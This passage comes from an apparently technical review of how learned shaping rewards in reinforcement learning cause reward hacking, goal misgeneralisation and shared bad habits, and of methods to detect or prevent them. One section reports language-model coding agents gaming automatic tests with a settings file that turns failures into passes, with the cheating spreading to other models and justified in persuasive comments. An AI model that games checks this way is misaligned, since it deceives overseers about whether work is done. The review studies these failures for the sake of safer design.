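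*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if its best policy earns less true reward than a chosen reference policy. For learned shaping, a natural reference would be a policy trained on the task reward alone. A shaping reward would then not count as hackable if its best policy did at least as well as the reference, even if it ranked many other policies wrongly.

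### Rewards that fit only the training conditions

An outer loop can have the right task reward and still choose a shaping reward that fails under other conditions. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a smaller version of Singh and colleagues' world of food and water. They trained ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again.

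The reward rankings had little in common. The rank correlation between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Ignoring ties, a reward that did better than another at 0.99 also did better at 0.8 only about 54% of the time. The correlation between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 was 0.11.

Some of this disagreement may be noise among rewards that work about equally well, since each ranking is based on ten agents per reward. But repeated tests confirmed large differences for particular rewards. In 1,000 further runs, one reward produced a total of about 94,300 fed steps per run with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 12,600 with 0.99. For an outer loop, finding the best reward matters more than ranking them all, and the best reward also changed between settings. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the best reward for one setting did significantly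 better there than one of the top three from another setting.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to design a reward for the task. Of the 22 whose entries the researchers could assess for overfitting, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly loose definition of overfitting, because a reward could meet it by doing badly with an algorithm that its designer never meant to use.

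Whether a reward led to the right behaviour could depend on the map. In the easiest layouts, with food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour if the agent learned perfectly. Only 14 also did so with food and water in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave 0.5 per step to an agent that was hungry but not thirsty, and 1 to an agent that was neither. In the easier layouts, the best policy was to go and eat. When the food was far away, the best policy was to stay hungry and collect 0.5 per step. An outer loop that tested this reward only in the easier layouts would have missed the problem.

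The opponents used in training also affect the agent's behaviour. Gran Turismo Sophy was too aggressive after training only against the game's built-in drivers, and less competitive after training against aggressive opponents. Racing only copies of itself left it unprepared for people, who may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained it against a mixture of opponents. The right collision penalty probably also depends on this mixture, so an outer loop that tuned the penalty against one type of driver might choose a poor value for another.

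The training horizon can also favour the wrong tactics. Sophy made ten decisions per second with a discount factor of 0.9896, and its passing reward was proportional to the distance it gained or lost relative to an opponent. Suppose it gains 10 metres now and loses them ten seconds later. Ignoring the reward's weight, the gain adds 10 and the loss subtracts 10 × 0.9896¹⁰⁰ = 3.5, for a total of 6.5. If it waits five seconds and then gains 10 metres with a pass that lasts, it receives 10 × 0.9896⁵⁰ = 5.9. This reward therefore favours the early pass, even though the car ends up behind.

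The calculation is consistent with a weakness that Wurman and colleagues describe. Sophy overtook at the first chance on a straight, which sometimes left its opponent room to overtake it in turn. The discount may not be the main cause, since the agent also received rewards for progress and penalties for collisions.

### Goals that outlast the training conditions

Agents can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

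Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal. This differs from reward hacking, in which the agent scores highly on its training reward. Here the agent scores poorly on that reward because going right no longer guarantees that it reaches the coin.

Different parts of one agent can learn different goals. The CoinRun agents had a policy and a critic, a second network that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. But the policy had learned to go right, so when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

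A third experiment is closer to reward shaping. In a maze with keys and chests, the agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was sensible. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because they offered more frequent feedback than chests.

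In a maze where the agent needs keys to open chests, a designer might well add a shaping reward for collecting keys. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares a reward for chests alone with a reward for both keys and chests in such mazes. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the two rewards lead to similar behaviour because the agent needs every key. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the added reward encourages long detours to collect keys the agent doesn't need.

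If an outer loop counted opened chests in the first type of maze, removing the reward for keys would therefore do little to raise the count. Removing it late in training might not help either. As long as every maze has too few keys, an agent that always collects them loses almost nothing, so further training does little to discourage this behaviour.

More varied training made the problem less common. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels made the CoinRun agents go for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in new levels.

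Each of these environments had a single agent, and Langosco and colleagues say that their formal definition doesn't naturally fit multi-agent systems. In a multi-agent game, the other players' behaviour could play the same role as the coin's position. If every opposing keeper in training leaves the left side of the goal open, an agent that has learned to shoot left earns the same reward as one that has learned to shoot where the keeper isn't. Their rewards differ only when they face a keeper who guards the left.

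### Habits that every agent shares

When agents train together, a bad habit can become so common that match results don't reveal it. The following example is hypothetical.

Suppose that in the two-a-side ball game, a team receives a bonus of 0.1 for every step on which it keeps a passing move going. A goal is worth 1 and ends the match. With γ = 0.99, passing for ever would be worth

$$0.1 + 0.1\gamma + 0.1\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1-0.99} = 10$$

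Even a team with an open goal would therefore do better to keep passing. The 45-second limit hardly matters, since 900 steps of passing are worth 9.999. Scoring becomes the better choice only in the last ten steps, or half a second. The bonus would have to be no more than about 0.01 per step to make passing worth less than an immediate goal throughout the match.

An outer loop based on wins should lower the passing bonus if some agents already have a small one. With a bonus of 0.005, endless passing is worth only 0.5, so those agents would shoot when they could. They would beat opponents that only passed, and other agents would copy their rewards.

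But if every agent starts with a bonus near 0.1, they all keep passing and most matches end without a goal. Every agent then has about the same rating, whatever its exact bonus. Under the rule from Capture the Flag, each change multiplies a reward by 0.8 or 1.2, so an agent's bonus would need 11 reductions in a row to fall from 0.1 to below 0.01. Passing would still be the better choice after the first ten, so selection would give agents with those reductions little or no advantage. An outer gradient would have the same problem, because a small change to the bonus in either direction would leave the task return at zero.

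Real agents act partly at random and learn imperfectly, so an agent with a slightly lower bonus might score a few more goals. Selection could then lower the bonus, though perhaps slowly. Starting with a wide range of bonus values would also help if some were below 0.01.

The habit would be harder to notice if matches still had winners. If every team passed for 40 seconds and then tried to score, some agents would still have higher ratings than others, and the average win rate would still be 50%, with draws counted as half a win. These relative results would show which team was best in the last five seconds, but not that every team had wasted the first 40.

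Agents may also depend on one another's habits. A player that stops passing gains little if its teammate still waits for the ball instead of following up its shots. Even with a better reward, the player could lose more matches than before until its teammate adapts. The passing habit could then persist after the bonus is removed, like the poor equilibria that potential-based shaping can steer agents into.

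Pan and colleagues cite two earlier cases that resemble parts of this example. In the Atari game Pong, an agent with a reward learned from human feedback hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. In a hide-and-seek game with several agents trained together, the reward omitted a penalty for leaving the play area, and the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly, which the rules allowed.

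In the closest case with both a learned reward and joint training, Abboud and Gal's pathfinding agents shared one policy network and learned to step back and forth for reward.

Bad habits can also spread between agents with separate networks. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small language models to write programs, with a reward for passing automatic tests. Before this training, the models had read documents about how the testing software worked. Some learned to pass without solving the task, for example by adding a settings file that made failed tests appear as passes. The researchers then gave other models between three and ten of these models' passing programs, from different tasks, as examples. The table lists how often five of those models cheated in their own programs, when the examples came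 from the model that mainly used the settings file:

| Model that saw the examples | With 3 examples | With 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The spread was far from universal. GPT-5.5 almost never cheated, and neither did most of the open-weight models tested.

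Hu and colleagues also built chains in which each agent's passing programs became examples for the next agent. Over the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheating. On tasks that a model could solve honestly at most half the time, the cheating persisted in several chains after the original agent had left. In one set of chains it increased, and the comments that justified it became more persuasive. Models that assigned tasks to other agents could also come to favour the ones that cheated.

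These agents influenced one another after training, and their rewards were not shaped. Population-based training is similar, though, because it copies agents with high scores. If cheating raised the outer score, weaker agents would copy the cheating agent's whole network and wouldn't need to learn to cheat from examples. The results also suggest that cheating would spread most easily where honest success was rare, which is where designers most need shaping.

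### From hand-set rewards to learned ones

Most of the evidence for these failures comes from rewards that nobody learned, and from one learner at a time:

| Case | Source of the reward | Learners |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | The game's own points | One |
| Gran Turismo Sophy | People tuned it by hand | One policy, with varied opponents |
| Nine faulty proxies | People wrote them | One |
| Food and water | A list of 5,196 candidates, and experts' designs | One |
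| Coins, keys and chests | The correct task reward | One |
| Pong | Learned from human feedback | One |
| Hide-and-seek | People wrote it | Several together |
| Coding agents | Faulty automatic tests | Trained separately |
| Pathfinding | Learned from rankings | 8 to 32 together |

The food-and-water experiment applies most directly to learned shaping. Trying thousands of rewards and keeping the one with the best task score is a simple outer loop, and which reward scored best depended on the algorithm's settings. Methods that use evolution, gradients or language models search more efficiently, but they also select rewards by their results under particular conditions.

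Examples with hand-set rewards may understate the risk of learned shaping when the task reward is faulty. An outer loop optimises the task score harder, and Pan and colleagues found that stronger optimisation often lowered the true reward. The same examples may overstate the risk when only the shaping reward is faulty. People had to notice that Sophy only followed its opponents, whereas an outer loop that counted wins could have corrected this without anyone watching a race.

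The effect of learned shaping on goal misgeneralisation is less clear. A reward for keys could strengthen the wrong goal, while a reward for moving towards the coin, wherever it was, might have taught the right one. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents without shaping, so their experiments can't show which effect is more common.

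## How can a designer detect or prevent such changes?

A designer can help prevent such changes by restricting the form of the shaping reward, fading it out, or limiting its weight based on task results. Inspecting the learned reward or testing the trained agents can only detect problems. None of these methods covers all four failures from the previous section, and none corrects a task reward that doesn't match what the designer wants.

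### Making the agent repay its bonuses

Potential-based shaping is safe because its rewards cancel over an episode, but many useful bonuses don't have that form. An exploration bonus, for example, rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, and the agent may keep collecting it instead of doing the task. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, convert such bonuses into a safe form. Their method, PBIM, which first appeared in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), pays the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode and then takes it all back:

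$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}}$$

Here $F_n$ is the bonus at step *n* and *N* is the number of steps. Dividing by powers of γ makes the final deduction larger to offset discounting. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent earns bonuses of 1, 0 and 1 in the first three steps of a four-step episode. The deduction at the last step is then 1/0.9³ + 1/0.9 = 2.48. Discounted back to the start, the bonuses are worth 1.81 and the deduction is worth −1.81.

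A more general version, generalized reward matching (GRM), lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus from the agent's reward. The designer must subtract each bonus exactly once, and never before the agent receives it. Both methods need a task that ends and a bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. Since the bonuses add nothing to any policy's return, this cancellation should also preserve best responses in a game, but Forbes and colleagues tested only single agents.

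In one test, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. Its bonus was 0.025 divided by the number of times it had visited its current square in that episode. With γ = 0.995, waiting for one step costs at most 0.005, while the second, third and fourth visits to a square earn 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.0063. The agent therefore gains by dawdling. These are the results for that setting, with versions of PBIM and GRM that also subtract the average bonus:

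| Extra reward | Training steps needed | Steps to the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never learned | – |
| Plain bonus | 6.1 million | 62 |
| PBIM | 1.3 million | 51 |
| GRM, repaid after 10 steps | 1.2 million | 38 |
| GRM, repaid after 1 step | 1.7 million | 38 |

The corrected bonuses led to faster learning and shorter routes. But PBIM never learned the task when it didn't subtract the average. Each row also seems to come from a single training run, so chance may explain the smaller differences.

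Deducting the bonuses later causes problems in long episodes. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards and episodes of up to 4,500 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start requires a deduction of about 4 × 10¹⁹ at the end. The agent soon learned to stand still and never scored. GRM with a delay of one step avoided the huge deductions but still did worse than the plain bonus. In the two-a-side ball game, which lasts up to 900 steps, a bonus of 1 at kick-off would require a deduction of about 8,400 at the end with γ = 0.99, but only 2.5 with γ = 0.999.

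### Correcting only the bonuses that mislead

ADOPS, the 2025 paper's own method, allows bonuses that don't cancel. The agent estimates its task return and bonus return separately, and the program changes a bonus only when that bonus would reverse the judgment of an action based on task return alone.

Suppose the current policy has an expected task return of 5 and an expected bonus return of 1, for a total of 6. The agent would prefer an action with a task return of 4 and a bonus return of 3, because the total is 7, even though its task return is lower. ADOPS lowers the bonus by slightly more than 1 to bring the total just below 6. If an action has a higher task return than the current policy but a low bonus, ADOPS raises the bonus until the action's total is at least as high as the policy's.

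The proof assumes that the estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm never settles on a policy that changing one action would clearly improve. Estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that phases in the correction gradually. This version scored higher than the plain bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, and every version of ADOPS beat PBIM and GRM.

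When several agents are learning at once, the correction could do harm because it evaluates each action against the other agents' current behavior. For the two agents that can only pick up an apple together, trying to pick it up lowers the expected task reward early in training, so ADOPS would cancel a bonus for trying and both agents would keep waiting. Phasing in the correction might avoid this if the agents learned to cooperate first.

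Even a perfect guarantee about optimal policies does not rule out other failures, such as agents habitually collecting keys they don't need or settling into a poor equilibrium of the original game.

### Removing the shaping before training ends

A simpler safeguard is to use shaping only at the start. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" in one-on-one contests, including sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. Winning was worth 1,000 and losing −1,000, but an untrained humanoid can't even stand. The agents therefore began with an exploration reward *s* for basics such as standing and moving towards a target, which gave way to the contest reward *R*:

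$$r_t = \alpha_t\, s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\, R_t$$

$R_t$ is zero until the contest ends. In most contests, the weight α fell from 1 to 0 over 500 rounds of training, or about 205 million steps. The agents typically spent 85–90% of their training on the contest reward alone.

Bansal and colleagues compared agents whose shaping reward was phased out during training with agents that received both the shaping and competition rewards in full throughout. The agents that kept both rewards lost clearly in sumo and penalty kicks. Their sumo wrestlers only stood and moved towards the centre of the ring. Their goalkeepers learned to stay upright but not to defend, and their kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

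The size of the shaping reward helps explain this. A humanoid received 5 for each step it stayed standing, and the discount factor was 0.995. Ignoring the time limit, standing forever was therefore worth up to 5/(1 − 0.995) = 1,000, as much as an immediate win. Bansal and colleagues hadn't tuned these weights, so a much smaller permanent reward might have done less damage. Their experiment shows that fading can fix the problems caused by a badly scaled shaping reward, but it doesn't show that fading works better than a well-scaled permanent reward.

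*HARL-A* (2025), a set of robot contests, separates the stages of training completely. Its sumo robots first learn to walk, then learn to push a block out of the ring, and finally compete for a reward based on which team leaves the ring.

Advice about actions can fade too. In the method of Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, called PIES, the agent learns one set of values from the task reward and another from the advice. It picks the action with the highest

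$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \xi\, Q_{\text{advice}}(s,a)$$

where ξ falls steadily from 1 to 0. The advice affects which experience the agent gathers, but never enters its estimate of the task return. In a tiny grid where the advice pointed away from the goal, agents still learned the shortest route. With good advice, they learned faster than unadvised agents on a larger grid and on cartpole.

However, Behboudian and colleagues chose how quickly to fade the advice based on its quality. In the tiny grid, bad advice disappeared after about 5 episodes and good advice after about 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't do this. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism, that a fixed schedule can waste experience on bad advice and end good advice too early.

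Some bonuses fade by themselves. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 result by Lidayan and colleagues for bonuses based on potentials that depend on the whole training history, never fall and have an upper limit. The share of a map that an agent has ever visited might be one such potential. Once the potential has almost stopped rising, the bonus is too small to make the agent's task return much lower than the best possible. The proof covers only a single agent.

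### Do habits survive the removal?

Agents can lose a useful behavior when the bonus that encouraged it is removed. On Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues faded an exploration bonus to zero halfway through training, as PIES does. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped quickly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Players in the prisoner's dilemma likewise defected again once the planner stopped rewarding cooperation.

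An unwanted habit can also persist if it doesn't hurt performance under the training conditions, or if neither teammate gains by dropping it alone. Bansal and colleagues couldn't determine how much their exploration reward still affected the final behaviour, because agents trained without it never learned the contests.

A designer can test for such changes by training two groups of agents with different shaping rewards, then removing the shaping and continuing to train until the results level off. If the groups still behave differently across several repetitions, the shaping probably caused the difference.

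Retraining can then show why a habit persists. The designer freezes three players in the ball game and retrains the fourth on goals alone. If the fourth player improves, its old policy wasn't a best response, and longer training without shaping may be enough. If it improves only when its teammate retrains too, the pair was probably stuck in a poor equilibrium.

### Letting task results set the weight

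*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduces EIPO, a method that adjusts the balance between task reward and bonus according to the agent's task results, which a fixed schedule does not take into account. EIPO looks for the policy with the highest total of task reward and bonus among those that earn as much task reward as the best policy trained for the task alone.

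The best possible task return is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it for comparison. The first policy, which also receives the bonus, has a weight of 1 + κ on its task reward. EIPO updates κ by

$$\kappa \leftarrow \kappa - \beta\,\big(J_{\text{task}}(\pi_{\text{mixed}}) - J_{\text{task}}(\pi_{\text{task}})\big)$$

where β is a step size. Suppose the mixed policy earns a task return of 8 and the task-only policy earns 10. With β = 0.1, κ rises by 0.2, and the task reward counts for more. If the mixed policy earns more than the task-only policy, κ falls and the bonus regains influence. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each learns from the other's, which works only if they behave similarly.

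Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with at least five runs per game. On average, a run with a plain exploration bonus had a 49% chance of beating a run trained on the task reward alone, so the bonus hurt about as often as it helped. EIPO had a 65% chance of beating the task reward alone and a 59% chance of beating a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. On games where the plain bonus was useful, EIPO did about as well as the best of the other methods. In most games κ rose during training, but in some it fell, which suggests that those agents needed more exploration towards the end.

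These results are good evidence for adjusting a bonus according to task performance, though EIPO had a less consistent advantage with a different exploration bonus. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method could balance other shaping rewards, but they didn't test this.

In a game, a fair comparison would require both policies to face the same opponents. The constraint is also looser when the task-only policy is worse. If every team in the ball game passes endlessly and nobody scores, both policies have a task return of zero, so the constraint does not cause EIPO to reduce the passing bonus.

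### Reading the learned reward

A designer can read a table of 13 event rewards in a minute and check it for loops. If an agent can collect a bonus on every step, the bonus divided by 1 − γ should stay well below the reward for success. The designer also needs to know how often each event happens, because small rewards add up. If a pass earns 0.05 and a goal earns 1, 40 passes in a match earn as much as two goals.

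The numbers in the table may differ from those used in training, because many programs rescale rewards as they run. Bahrpeyma warns that rescaling the combined reward can change the balance between the task and shaping rewards. A designer would be able to detect this by recording the two separately.

A neural network has no such table, but the designer can feed it recorded situations and change one detail at a time, such as the distance to the nearest opponent, to see how the reward changes. The diagnostic program in the Overcooked experiments worked in a similar way. These probes cover only the situations that someone thinks to try. Even a designer who completely understood the reward couldn't tell from it alone which of several equilibria the agents had reached.

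### Choosing opponents for a test

A designer should measure task scores in matches with the shaping reward switched off, and against opponents from outside the training group. Bansal and colleagues found that agents trained for a long time adapted to their particular opponent and did poorly against opponents from other training runs.

Training against more varied opponents reduced the problem. Humanoid sumo wrestlers that trained only against the latest version of their opponent won 25% of their matches against three other groups. A group that trained against versions from the latter half of the opponent's history won 63%. Ants did best when they trained against versions from the whole history. Training three policies together as a pool also produced stronger humanoids than training one policy against itself, but made little difference for ants.

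Tests against familiar opponents can still miss a weakness, so the designer should also train a new team solely to beat the finished one, whose policies stay frozen. People can play this role too, as the two professional testers did in Capture the Flag. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

### A test plan for the ball game

Suppose a designer has trained teams for the two-a-side ball game with learned shaping weights. A sensible plan starts with at least five separate training runs, and as many runs with simple fixed weights for comparison. The designer writes down what would count as a failure before looking at the results, then freezes the policies and runs these tests:

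| Test | Procedure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | Play 1,000 matches against each of several fixed teams, counting only goals | Results no better than with fixed weights |
| Unfamiliar opponents | Play teams from other training runs, and a team trained only to beat this one | A much lower score than against familiar teams |
| Unfamiliar partner | Replace one player with a player from another run | The pair stops functioning |
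| Open goal | Give a player the ball in front of an empty goal with 40, 20 and 5 seconds left | It shoots promptly only near the end |
| New conditions | Change the size of the pitch, the length of the match and the starting positions | A habit continues where it no longer helps |
| Retraining | Turn shaping off and retrain one player, then both teammates | The pair improves but one player alone does not |

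With 1,000 matches, chance can shift a win rate by about three percentage points either way. That margin doesn't include luck in training, so the plan needs several training runs. The designer should report the result against each fixed team separately, because in this game team A can beat team B and B can beat team C while C beats A.

The open-goal test is meant to detect the hypothetical teams that pass for 40 seconds before trying to score, because a player on such a team would reveal the habit by ignoring an empty goal.

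The designer should also track things that no reward measures, such as the distance between teammates, unproductive passes, and collisions. For example, counting the targets reached exposed the pathfinding agents that stepped back and forth.

### When the task reward is wrong

Suppose the designer wants clean football, but the task reward counts only goals, and a player can win by pinning an opponent against the wall. PBIM would keep pinning optimal. Fading out the shaping would leave only the task reward, which favours pinning, and EIPO would push an agent towards pinning if the task-only policy scored more goals by doing it. The team might also pass every test of its task score. Bahrpeyma notes that potential-based shaping assumes the task reward is correct.

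A person watching the matches could recognise the pinning as foul play, much as stewards and test drivers recognised aggressive driving in Gran Turismo. Bansal and colleagues changed a reward because of how the play looked. They gave successful goalkeepers an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end, which made the defending look more realistic.

Human reviewers can miss rare behaviour. If a foul happens in one match out of 200, someone who watches 50 random matches has only a 22% chance of seeing it. Reviewers should therefore watch some random matches and also those with the most unusual counts, such as the most collisions. They may also disagree about whether what they see is wrong. If they agree that it is, the designer has to change the task reward and run the outer loop again, because the old shaping reward was selected for the old goal.
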